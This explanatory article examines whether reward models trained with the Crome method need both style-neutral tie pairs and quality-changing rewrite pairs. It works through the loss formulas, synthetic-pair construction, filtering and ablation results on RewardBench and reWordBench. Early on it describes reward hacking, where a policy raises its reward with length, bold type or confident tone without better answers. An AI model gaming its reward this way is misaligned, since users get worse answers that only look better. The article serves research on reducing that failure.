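# Do reward models need both style-neutral and quality-changing training pairs? The ablation evidence

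## What are the two kinds of training pair, and what would it take to test them separately?

A reward model, usually adapted from a language model, scores answers to prompts. Developers train it on judgements by people or other AI systems about which of two answers is better. They then use it to train another language model, called the policy, or to choose among the policy's answers. Training a policy this way is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method of shaping how language models behave.

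Reward models often score answers higher for length, bold type or a confident tone. A policy trained on these scores can raise its reward by producing more of these features without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. One remedy is to add synthetic pairs of answers to the reward model's training data. Neutral pairs contain two answers that differ in style but deserve the same score, and they are labelled as ties. Quality-changing pairs contain an answer and a better or worse rewrite, and the label marks the better one as preferred. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and partner universities, introduces Crome, a method that uses both kinds. It is hard to determine whether a reward model needs both.

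### How a reward model learns, and how a policy uses it

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who wrote on paired comparisons in 1952, every answer gets its own score r. The gap between two scores fixes the probability that answer A beats answer B:

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

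Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

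A pairwise model reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one, rather than scoring each answer separately. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of "A" as the strength of the preference and randomly swaps the order of the answers so that the model cannot learn to favour a position.

Once trained, the reward model can steer a policy in several ways. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

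average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where y is the policy's answer. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged: it samples n answers and keeps the one the reward model rates highest. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used n = 64. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate scoring step, and a reward model can supply those labels. All of these methods pass the reward model's mistakes on to the answers that users see.

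### How a reward model comes to count words

Suppose that in 80% of the training pairs the preferred answer is the longer one. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can then reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A Bradley-Terry model that scores the longer answer 1.39 points higher in every pair also reduces its average loss from 0.69 to 0.50 without using the content.

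Length in this example is a spurious attribute because it goes with preferred answers in the data without making them better. Accuracy would be a quality attribute, which does make an answer better for its prompt. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary preference data may not be enough to separate the two. First, both answers in a pair normally address the prompt, so a model can do well by comparing surface features and ignoring the prompt. Second, nobody can list all the surface features in advance, so correcting for them one at a time will miss some. In the extreme case, where quality and a spurious attribute always rise together, no one can tell from the data which one the judges cared about.

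The 80% figure is an illustration, and in real data a weaker tilt can still mislead a reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets that leaned only slightly towards longer answers, yet reward models trained on them gave scores that rose strongly with length. They then replaced the learned reward with a formula based on length alone. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, AI judges preferred the policy trained with this formula to its starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the real reward model. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 64% and 63%.

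Reward models can also be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on school mathematics, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words and then with a padded correct one of about 480. Length affected the accuracy of all five. An older model favoured padding, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it, sometimes so heavily that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Marking the shorter answer as the winner in training pairs is therefore risky. A tie label directly reflects the aim, which is for length to have no effect of its own in either direction.

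### One prompt, two pairs

Wu and colleagues use the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" as an illustration. A good answer is "Dolphin and shark." The pairs below are invented, but each has the form that its kind of training requires.

| Kind of pair | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Label | What it should teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Dolphin and shark. | Sure! Two animal species that live in the ocean are the **dolphin** and the **shark**. | Tie | The greeting, the bold type and the extra words earn nothing |
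| Quality-changing | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphin and camel. | Answer 1 preferred | Accuracy counts, even when length and format are identical |

A reward model that only counts words gets both of these pairs wrong. It gives the shark and camel answers the same score when the label specifies a gap, and it scores the chatty answer above the plain one when the label specifies no gap. But a model could fit either pair alone and still score other answers badly. It would fit the neutral pair if it gave every answer the same score. A model that had learned where camels live could still favour long answers, because the two answers in the quality-changing pair are the same length and so provide no evidence about length.

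Wu and colleagues note that exact equivalence is hard to guarantee in practice, since even putting quotation marks around an answer might count as worse style. Some readers would prefer the plain answer in the neutral pair above, and for them the tie label is slightly wrong.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier methods along these lines, describing RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, as weakening the link from spurious attributes to the score, and Crome as strengthening the link from quality attributes. This division is a little too neat, because Crome also trains on neutral pairs, and RRM also trains on pairs in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to an answer to some other prompt. Comparing the two complete methods therefore cannot show what either kind of pair contributes.

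### The four-arm test

What can show it is an experiment with four arms, that is, four versions of the training recipe that are alike except for the pairs added:

- **Baseline:** the original preference data only.
- **Neutral only:** the original data plus neutral pairs.
- **Quality only:** the original data plus quality-changing pairs.
- **Both:** the original data plus both kinds.

Statisticians know this as a two-by-two factorial design. Its particular product is the interaction:

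interaction = (both) − (quality only) − (neutral only) + (baseline)

The same quantity is easier to understand as [(both) − (neutral only)] − [(quality only) − (baseline)]. This is the gain from quality-changing pairs when neutral pairs are present, minus the gain when neutral pairs are absent. A positive interaction means each kind of pair produces a larger gain when the other is present.

People who say that two kinds of training data "work together" may mean any of three things. In the invented accuracies below, neutral pairs alone add 2 points to a baseline of 80 and quality-changing pairs alone add 4 in all three cases. The cases differ only in the score from training on both kinds together.

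| What happened | Baseline | Neutral only | Quality only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The combination is no better than quality-changing pairs alone | 80 | 82 | 84 | 84 | −2 |
| The combination beats either part | 80 | 82 | 84 | 85 | −1 |
| The gains add up | 80 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 0 |
| The gains exceed their sum | 80 | 82 | 84 | 89 | +3 |

A developer who wants the best reward model has reason to train on both kinds of pair even if the combined score is 85, because that is still the highest of the four scores. The negative interaction only means that the two kinds partly fix the same errors. The stronger claim, that each kind makes the other more effective, would need a combined score more like 89. Testing that claim requires all four arms, and Srivastava and colleagues report no neutral-only arm for Crome.

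Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, an interaction measured in percentage points can be misleading. If the baseline scores 90% and each single-kind arm scores 95%, the combined arm would need 100% for the gains to add up. But if each kind of pair multiplies the odds of a correct choice by the same factor whether or not the other is present, the combined arm scores 97.6%. The interaction is then −2.4 points, even though neither kind reduces the other's effect on the odds. When scores are already near 100%, a small negative interaction is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds interfere with each other.

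### Equal numbers of pairs, and several seeds

Extra training data can help regardless of what it contains. If the combined arm receives 60,000 neutral pairs and 60,000 quality-changing pairs while each single-kind arm receives only 60,000 pairs, the combined arm may do better because it has twice as much data. The difference in size can be large in practice. Crome's final training set is about 3.5 times as big as the original data, so a single pass over it also updates the model about 3.5 times as often.

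Lu and colleagues controlled for dataset size. They trained a component that reconstructs a prompt from an answer, and tested whether it could tell a preferred answer from a restyled copy. One version learned from 20,000 prompts with four answers each, and another from 80,000 prompts with one answer each. The version with four answers per prompt did better, at 87.7% accuracy, and volume cannot explain the difference because both versions learned from the same number of answers. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on reward models. Adding paraphrased answers as ordinary extra data cut the accuracy lost to harmless edits of chat prompts from 15.3 points to 12.2. Using the same paraphrases to penalise any difference in score between an answer and its paraphrase cut the loss to 7.9 points. Some of the benefit came from the additional data, but more came from how the training used it.

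An experimenter can equalise the four arms in two ways, which answer different questions. The first is to give the combined arm 30,000 pairs of each kind. This shows how best to use a fixed number of synthetic pairs, but it halves the amount of each kind, so the interaction formula no longer compares equal amounts. The second is to add ordinary preference pairs, with 120,000 going to the baseline, 60,000 to each single-kind arm and none to the combined arm. Every arm then has the same total, each kind of synthetic pair is either absent or present in full, and the experiment tests whether a synthetic pair is more useful than another ordinary one.

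The test also has to control for chance. A random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, and a different seed yields a different reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten scoring heads, trained on the same data on top of one shared model, gave substantially different rewards to identical answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) finds that the 25 reward models it compares diverge on data unlike their training data. Two models whose underlying language models came from different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

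Benchmark scores also vary between training runs. Srivastava and colleagues trained their main models three times each. The ordinary pairwise model averaged 81.22% on RewardBench with a standard deviation of 0.56 points, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model averaged 69.30% on the safety questions with a standard deviation of 3.61. The interaction is noisier than a single score because it combines four of them. If the arms vary independently and by the same amount, its standard deviation is twice that of one arm. At 0.56 points per arm and one run each, that is 1.1 points, enough to make the 85 and the 86 in the table above hard to tell apart. Averaging three runs per arm reduces it to about 0.65.

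### What the two benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one verifiably better than the other. A reward model gets a prompt right when it rates the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. The prompts fall into four categories.

| Category | Prompts | What the reward model has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Good answers to open-ended requests from weaker ones |
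| Chat-Hard | 456 | Good answers from near misses, including polished replies to a subtly different request |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals from harmful answers, and helpful answers from needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code from buggy code, and correct mathematics from flawed solutions |

The overall score is usually the unweighted mean of the four category scores, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) explains, and the averages reported for Crome are calculated the same way. A Chat prompt therefore counts about four times as much as a Reasoning prompt. Scores in the smaller categories are also less precise. One prompt changes the Chat-Hard score by 0.22 points, and at 70% accuracy the sampling error is about 2 points, although comparing arms on the same prompts removes some of it.

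Every RewardBench item has a preferred answer, so the benchmark cannot directly test whether a reward model treats equally good answers equally. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a Ties category to test this, with questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where "red" and "green" are both right. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 overall than on the original.

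reWordBench approaches style from another side. Wu and colleagues took the RewardBench items and applied 28 kinds of edit that should leave the ranking of the two answers unchanged. One edit puts spaces round every punctuation mark, so that the good answer to the ocean prompt becomes "Dolphin and shark ." Another paraphrases everything: the prompt becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" and the answer "Shark and dolphin." Neither edit gives a reward model any reason to change its mind, but in these tests leading models often did. The most telling edit exploits a flaw in RewardBench itself. In its mathematics items the correct solution always presents the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

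Wu and colleagues had not released their edited data, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark, reWordBench, from the published description and report results on 23 edits. Their figures can therefore be compared with one another, but less safely with those of Wu and colleagues. Their main figure is accuracy after editing, which can be high because the edits do not affect the reward model or because the model ranked more of the answers correctly to begin with. The fall in accuracy between the original and edited items better isolates the effect of the edits, but a model that guesses at random would also show no fall.

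## How does Crome make the pairs and train on them?

Crome starts from UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 preference pairs, and adds synthetic ones. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists what makes a good answer to each prompt, then rewrites the existing answers to be better or worse on one item of that list. Each rewrite and its original form a quality-changing pair. The main version of Crome makes neutral pairs by moving two answers to a prompt that neither addresses.

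### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In Crome's graph, an answer A to a prompt Q has quality attributes C(A), such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes SP(A), such as length and politeness. The main assumption concerns the true reward R*, the score that an ideal judge would give:

R*(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A))

The spurious attributes do not appear on the right-hand side. Two answers to the same prompt that match on every quality attribute therefore deserve the same score, however different they look, which justifies labeling them a tie.

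Spurious attributes can still correlate with high rewards in the training data. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this partly to hidden common causes, such as the habits of the people or models that wrote the answers. For example, a careful but wordy writer produces answers that are both accurate and long. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the link between quality and reward would stay the same if other people labelled the answers or other models wrote them, while the links between style and reward might change. If so, a reward model that relies on quality should cope better with unfamiliar answers.

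The graph behind RRM, the earlier method, separates a signal that depends on both the prompt and the answers from "artifacts" that depend on the answers alone. Liu and colleagues count bold type and bullet points among the artifacts. In Crome, which attributes matter depends on the prompt, so the same feature can be spurious for one prompt and a mark of quality for another. For example, a table is decoration in many answers but part of the task when the user asks for one.

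The June 2025 preprint also contained a theorem based on Crome's graph. Srivastava and colleagues treated every attribute as a yes-or-no variable and assumed that changing a quality attribute leaves all spurious attributes unchanged. Under these and other idealised conditions, a model fitted to quality-changing pairs recovers the true weights of the quality attributes, with an error that depends only weakly on the number of spurious attributes. The theorem does not involve neutral pairs. The assumption that spurious attributes stay unchanged is unrealistic, since a rewrite that improves an answer often changes its style as well. The conference version drops the theorem and describes the graph as conceptual.

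### Five attributes for each prompt

The true quality attributes are unknown, so Crome uses Gemini to approximate them. Gemini receives a prompt and its two original answers, and returns five attributes that are meant not to overlap, with importance weights that add up to 1. The training loss doesn't use the weights. The attributes vary with the task. Gemini's list included fluency and grammar for a translation from Italian into Polish, and correctness and code quality for a programming question.

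A further prompt has Gemini list, for each attribute, five concrete elements that raise or lower it. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, a user asks, "Can you provide a table showing two potential causes for global warming?" The preferred answer introduces a table of greenhouse gas emissions and land use changes, explains how each warms the planet, and adds that there are other causes. The rejected answer has a sparser table and ends by referring the reader to a "Table 1" that does not exist. Gemini's elements for clarity include explaining how each cause leads to warming, which raises clarity, and pointing to unavailable sources, which lowers it.

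The five attributes on this list include format, although formatting is a standard example of a spurious attribute. Including it makes sense here because the user asked for a table. When Gemini lists format as a quality attribute, the quality-changing pairs train the reward model to notice it, so Crome does not train the model to ignore formatting everywhere.

### Rewriting one attribute at a time

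Gemini rewrites the rejected answer upward and the preferred answer downward, once for each attribute. Every original pair thus yields up to ten quality-changing pairs. In an upward pair, the improved rewrite beats the rejected answer it came from. In a downward pair, the preferred answer beats its damaged rewrite. The instructions ask for a change that is "significant but isolated", leaving everything else in the answer alone. These are the edits for the global-warming prompt:

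| Attribute | Weight | Preferred answer, made worse | Rejected answer, made better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | States that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" | Explains the greenhouse effect and the heating of dark surfaces |
| Completeness | 0.25 | Leaves the description cells of the table empty | Adds the effect on temperature and a note that other causes exist |
| Clarity | 0.20 | Omits how each cause leads to warming | Explains the term "albedo" and adds an example |
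| Format | 0.15 | Runs the contents of the table together as plain text | Adds a sentence to introduce the table |
| Conciseness | 0.10 | Adds padding and repeats itself | Drops the table's header row and keeps the descriptions word for word |

Because the pairs run in both directions, any mannerism that Gemini leaves in its rewrites appears in the winning answer of every upward pair and the losing answer of every downward pair. Before any filtering, the reward model therefore gains little by favouring or penalising text that sounds like Gemini.

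After the rewriting, a language model checks each edit and passes the pair only if the target attribute has changed noticeably and nothing else has. In the example, nine of the ten edits passed. The conciseness upgrade failed, but Srivastava and colleagues still use it in the main text to illustrate quality-changing pairs.

The check looks lenient, because the edits in the example are not well isolated. The upgrades for accuracy, completeness and clarity all add nearly the same sentence about gases trapping heat, and all five upgrades delete the stray reference to "Table 1". The labels are still right, since each upgraded answer that passed is better than the original. But a reward model trained on these pairs gets less separate information about each attribute than it would if each edit changed only one.

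Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether the rewriting had introduced new biases. The two answers tended to be closer in length in the quality-changing pairs than in the original data, so the rewrites do not appear to teach a stronger preference for long answers. Another language model rated the answers for sycophancy (excessive flattery of or agreement with the user), and the upgraded answers scored about as low as the rejected answers they came from.

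The evidence on harmful requests is weaker. Upgraded answers to these requests contained a refusal 21% of the time, compared with 17% for the originally preferred answers, but the standard deviations were 13 and 9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The published instructions for making answers worse are marked as being for non-safety prompts. The paper prints none for safety prompts, so anyone trying to reproduce Crome's safety results would have to guess at that step.

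### Three ways to make a neutral pair

**Irrelevant-query neutrals (IQN)** require no rewriting. Crome takes two answers to one prompt, places both under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. In one example, both answers discuss the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher, and the new prompt asks about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for sending data between devices. One answer may cover the play more fully, but neither answers the new question.

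RRM (Liu et al.) uses the same rule, labeling any two off-topic answers a tie. Crome extends the rule to its own rewrites. In the global-warming example, the accuracy upgrade beats the original answer under the real prompt but ties with it under an unrelated one. Any style changes from the upgrade are also present in the tied pair, where they give the upgrade no advantage.

**Causally aligned neutrals (CAN)** keep the real prompt. A language model compares the content of the preferred and rejected answers attribute by attribute, ignoring style. It then rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. For the global-warming prompt, a successful rewrite would add the missing explanations to the barer table without the other answer's chatty opening. However, the model is told both to retain the original meaning and to match the better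 answer's content, and it cannot do both when the original meaning is wrong.

**Paraphrase neutrals (PARA)** pair an answer with a paraphrase of itself, again under the real prompt. The paraphrase should differ in style but keep the same content, yet the published instruction is to paraphrase the text "while maintaining the style". A model that follows this instruction would change the wording but leave length, layout and tone mostly the same, which are the features that reward models most often overvalue.

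Srivastava and colleagues prefer IQN mainly because it leaves the answers unchanged, whereas any rewrite risks changing quality along with style. A paraphrase may lose a detail, and they found that CAN rewrites matched the better answer's content only imperfectly. With IQN, the label does not depend on how well a model rewrites, and nobody has to list the spurious attributes beforehand. Two answers by different writers differ in many small ways, and a tie label under an unrelated prompt covers all of them at once. IQN also takes little compute, since it reuses existing answers. It scored highest of the three on RewardBench, though not on reWordBench.

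But IQN pairs differ from the usual style-swapped pairs, such as the two dolphin and shark answers in the previous section, which both answer the prompt and differ only in presentation. In an IQN pair, neither answer addresses the prompt, and the two may differ in accuracy and completeness as well as in style. A tie between them is therefore direct evidence about how to score off-topic answers but only indirect evidence about how to score relevant ones.

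A simple invented reward model shows the gap:

score = relevance × (quality + b × length)

Relevance is 1 for an answer that addresses the prompt and 0 for one that does not. Under an unrelated prompt both answers score 0, so this model fits every IQN pair perfectly whatever the value of b. Under the real prompt it still rewards length. Srivastava and colleagues' account of IQN permits this behaviour, because it says bullet points should earn a reward only when the answer's content is relevant to the prompt. IQN does penalise a style bonus that applies regardless of the prompt. Training against that bonus may also weaken the preference for style among relevant answers, but the labels do not guarantee it.

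Of the three types, CAN comes closest to a style-swapped pair because it tries to match the content of two relevant answers while leaving their styles different. An ablation arm described as adding "neutral pairs" may have trained the reward model on off-topic answers, aligned rewrites or paraphrases that kept their style, and the evidence about style depends on which type was used.

### Which pairs survive the filter

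For each original pair, Crome adds ten quality-changing pairs and about ten neutral pairs. Together with the originals, these make about 1.26 million pairs, 21 times the size of UltraFeedback. The reward model would learn little from many of them, because an ordinary reward model already ranks them correctly. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a baseline model on the original data alone and use it to choose among the synthetic pairs.

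For answers A and B, let p be the baseline's probability that B is better. The target is 1 if the label prefers B, 0 if it prefers A, and 0.5 for a tie. The filter keeps the pair if

|p − target| > 0.2

The probabilities in these examples are invented:

| Label | Baseline's p | Distance from target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B preferred | 0.95 | 0.05 | Dropped |
| B preferred | 0.70 | 0.30 | Kept |
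| B preferred | 0.20 | 0.80 | Kept |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.05 | Dropped |
| Tie | 0.85 | 0.35 | Kept |

Srivastava and colleagues describe the surviving pairs as those on which the baseline is uncertain or wrong. That fits the quality-changing pairs. The IQN pairs are ties, so uncertainty is the correct response, and the filter keeps only those on which the baseline wrongly prefers one answer, with p below 0.3 or above 0.7. In a Bradley-Terry model, this means that the scores of two answers that are equally useless for the prompt differ by more than about 0.85 points.

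The filter can also concentrate labelling errors. If Gemini introduces a mistake while trying to make an answer more accurate, a good baseline will score the original higher. This contradicts the label, so the filter will keep the pair, while it removes easy pairs that are correctly labelled. The earlier check on the rewrites is therefore important, but it let several poorly isolated edits through in the global-warming example.

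Checking and filtering leave 150,000 synthetic pairs, about one in eight of those generated. These bring the total to about 210,000 pairs, or 3.5 times the original data.

The conference version of the paper gives ten neutral pairs for each original pair, but the preprint gives only one, which would make the starting pool 12 times the original size instead of 21. Both versions report the same final size, but neither reports how many of the surviving pairs are neutral, so the balance between the two kinds of pair in Crome's training data is unknown.

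### The loss

Original and quality-changing pairs use the standard preference loss, −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. A neutral pair has no preferred answer, so Δ is simply the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, and the loss averages the penalties for the two possible verdicts:

tie loss = −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This equals the ordinary loss for a pair on which judges split evenly. It is smallest at Δ = 0, where it is log 2, or 0.69. It cannot reach zero, because even a perfect prediction of 50% leaves the outcome of each comparison uncertain. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as Δ grows, is

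σ(Δ) − ½

The gradient is positive when the first answer scores higher and negative when the second does, so training shrinks the gap in either case.

If the first answer in a pair scores two points higher than the second, then σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12, and the loss is ½(0.13 + 2.13) = 1.13, compared with 0.69 for equal scores. The gradient is 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38, so a training step will narrow the gap. For large gaps the gradient levels off at ½, which limits the effect of any single pair on training.

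The loss also shows why IQN makes the prompt matter. Suppose the same two answers appear once under their real prompt, where the first is preferred, and once under an unrelated prompt, where they tie. A reward model whose scores don't depend on the prompt must give the same Δ both times. Its combined loss is lowest at Δ = log 3, or about 1.1, where the loss is 1.12 and the first answer has a 75% chance of winning in both cases. A model whose scores depend on the prompt can give a large gap in the first case and none in the second, which brings the combined loss close to 0.69.

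The full loss in the paper contains a sign error. As Srivastava and colleagues print it, the formula has the form

L = preference loss − λ × tie loss

where λ sets the weight of the neutral pairs. The tie loss already contains a minus sign of its own, and the extra one in front reverses its effect. For the pair with a two-point gap, the printed term contributes −1.13 when λ = 1, compared with −0.69 for equal scores. Since training minimises the total, it would widen the gap, and it could go on lowering the loss without limit by making the gap ever larger. The intended formula must be

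L = preference loss + λ × tie loss

The accompanying text supports this reading, since it describes the term as pushing Δ towards zero. Srivastava and colleagues also join the two parts with a plus sign in the preprint's theoretical appendix, although they define the tie loss there with an extra minus sign. The error is probably only in the printed formulas, because a model trained to score off-topic answers as far apart as possible would be unlikely to produce the results they report.

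The value of λ is also slightly unclear, because the main text sets it to 1 for the experiments while the appendix describes it as tuned on a validation set. Even at λ = 1, the two kinds of pair need not have equal influence, because the formula sums the losses over all pairs. Doubling the number of neutral pairs would double the weight of the tie term, so this number, which the paper does not report, affects the objective as well as the amount of data.

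### Training the reward models

Srivastava and colleagues apply this method to three open-weight language models: Gemma-2-9B-IT and Gemma-2-2B from Google, and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba. The number before the "B" is the approximate size in billions of parameters. They build a Bradley-Terry model and a pairwise model from each one. In the pairwise model, the log-odds of answering "A" replace Δ, and a tie label trains the model to give "A" and "B" equal probabilities.

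Each reward model trains on its data once, with a learning rate of one millionth and batches of 256 pairs, so 210,000 pairs take about 820 updates. A run takes 10 to 16 hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.

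## Does adding neutral pairs improve on quality-changing pairs alone?

Adding neutral pairs to quality-changing pairs improved Crome's reward models on some benchmarks but not others, depending on the type of neutral pair. IQN pairs, which place two answers under an unrelated prompt, raised accuracy by about 1.9 points on RewardBench but did not raise it on reWordBench, where the prompts and answers contain harmless edits. CAN pairs, which match two answers in content but not in style, added 3.3 points on reWordBench and nothing on RewardBench. Only adding a mixture of IQN and CAN pairs improved accuracy on both benchmarks.

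These figures come from an ablation by Srivastava and colleagues, who trained five pairwise reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT. They trained one on the original preferences and quality-changing pairs. They trained the other four on the same data plus neutral pairs: IQN pairs, PARA pairs (an answer and its paraphrase), CAN pairs, or equal numbers of IQN and CAN pairs. The first model corresponds to the quality-only arm of the four-arm test, and the other four are versions of the combined arm.

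The results below are percentage-point gains over RRM, the earlier method of Liu and colleagues, which scored 82.53% on RewardBench in this comparison.

| Synthetic pairs | RewardBench average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-changing only | +3.5 | +0.3 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Quality-changing and IQN | +5.4 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
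| Quality-changing and PARA | +3.3 | +0.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Quality-changing and CAN | +3.4 | +0.6 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Quality-changing, IQN and CAN | +4.6 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

Subtracting the quality-only row's gain over RRM from the gain in one of the rows below it measures what neutral pairs add, because RRM's score cancels out. For IQN on RewardBench, the difference is 5.4 − 3.5 = 1.9 points. A gain over RRM does not measure this by itself, because RRM also trains on ties between off-topic answers.

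Most of Crome's improvement comes from the quality-changing pairs. With no synthetic pairs, the same kind of reward model averages 81.2% on RewardBench over three runs. Adding quality-changing pairs raises this to about 86.0%, and then adding IQN pairs raises it to 87.9%. On reWordBench, quality-changing pairs alone raise accuracy from about 60% to at least 73%.

### The best version depends on the benchmark

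IQN, the main version of Crome, has the highest RewardBench score of the five models and the lowest reWordBench score. Srivastava and colleagues write that "All neutral variants outperform the causal-only CROME-C model", where CROME-C is the quality-only model. This claim does not hold on either benchmark alone. On RewardBench, the PARA and CAN versions score 0.2 and 0.1 points below the quality-only model, and on reWordBench, IQN scores 1.1 points below it. The claim is true only in the sense that each neutral version beats the quality-only model on at least one of the two benchmarks.

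Srivastava and colleagues also conclude that quality-changing pairs combined with IQN produce the most robust reward models. This is hard to reconcile with their own reWordBench results. In the June 2025 preprint, they noted that CAN did best on reWordBench. The conference version omits this remark, although its chart still includes the result.

The fall in accuracy from RewardBench to reWordBench isolates the effect of the edits better than the reWordBench score alone. RRM's accuracy falls by about 18 points. Compared with RRM's, the fall is 5.7 points smaller for the quality-only model, 9.1 points smaller for the CAN version, and only 2.7 points smaller for the IQN version. By this measure, adding IQN pairs made the model more sensitive to harmless edits, although most of the difference comes from its higher score on the original items. The measure is rough, because the RewardBench figure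 averages four categories while the reWordBench figure averages 23 edits, some of which apply to a single category.

Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. On Chat-Hard prompts, its accuracy was lower than a standard model's on the original items (66.4% vs. 70.6%) but higher on the edited items (57.7% vs. 54.1%). Although their data and loss differ from Crome's, training on rewritten answers helped more with edited text than with the original benchmark in both experiments.

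### Nearly all of the IQN gain comes from Chat-Hard

The next table shows the results of the four versions with neutral pairs minus the quality-only results. The row weighted by prompt count is a new calculation from the published category scores.

| Change from quality-changing pairs alone | IQN | PARA | CAN | IQN and CAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (358 prompts) | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Chat-Hard (456) | +7.7 | −0.6 | +1.7 | +5.9 |
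| Safety (740) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Reasoning (1,431) | +0.2 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| RewardBench, categories weighted equally | +1.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| RewardBench, weighted by prompt count | +1.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| reWordBench | −1.1 | +0.7 | +3.3 | +2.1 |

The four categories are weighted equally, so the 7.7-point gain on Chat-Hard adds 7.7 / 4 = 1.9 points to the average, which is the entire IQN gain. The changes in the other three categories almost cancel out, and the 0.3-point gain on Chat corresponds to a single prompt.

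Chat-Hard contains only 15% of the prompts, so its influence shrinks when every prompt counts equally:

(358 × 0.3 + 456 × 7.7 − 740 × 0.3 + 1,431 × 0.2) / 2,985 = 1.2 points

This is a net gain of about 37 correctly ranked prompts out of 2,985, and 35 of them are in Chat-Hard, so nearly all of the 1.9-point improvement comes from one kind of prompt. Weighting all prompts equally is not necessarily fairer, because RewardBench's large number of Reasoning prompts mainly reflects what data was available. Its code questions, for example, repeat one set of 164 problems in six programming languages.

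The same reweighting cuts the gain for the mixture of IQN and CAN from 1.1 points to 0.3, or about eight prompts. The mixture is the only version that wins on both benchmarks, and this result depends partly on the extra weight RewardBench gives to Chat-Hard.

Lambert and colleagues took 319 of the 456 Chat-Hard prompts from adversarial sets designed to fool language model judges. In about half of Chat-Hard, the designers produced the worse answer from a prompt similar to the real one. A model that improves on these items may have become better at checking whether an answer fits its prompt, as well as less easily swayed by style.

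The Chat-Hard scores also fall into two groups. The ordinary reward model averages 63.6%, the version with quality-changing pairs alone about 65.0%, PARA about 64.4% and CAN about 66.7%. The mixture of IQN and CAN scores 70.9%, RRM 72.0% and the IQN version 72.7%. The three models above 70% are the only ones that trained on answers placed under the wrong prompt. Quality-changing pairs alone raise the ordinary model's score by only about 1.4 points here, though they greatly improve Safety and Reasoning.

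Adding CAN pairs reduces the Reasoning gain over RRM from 7.0 points to 4.5, which is enough to cancel their benefit on Chat-Hard. This is possibly because a rewrite may leave an error in a solution that is then labeled as equal to a correct one. Lambert and colleagues give mathematics and code equal weight in the Reasoning score, although there are 447 mathematics problems and 984 code problems. If the whole loss were in mathematics, it would be about 22 problems, and if it were all in code, about 49. Srivastava and colleagues do not report the two separately, so it is unclear which kind of reasoning got worse.

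### Could the differences be chance?

The IQN gain on Chat-Hard is probably too large to be an accident of which prompts the benchmark contains. Let b be the number of prompts that only the IQN version ranks correctly, and c the number that only the quality-only model ranks correctly. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

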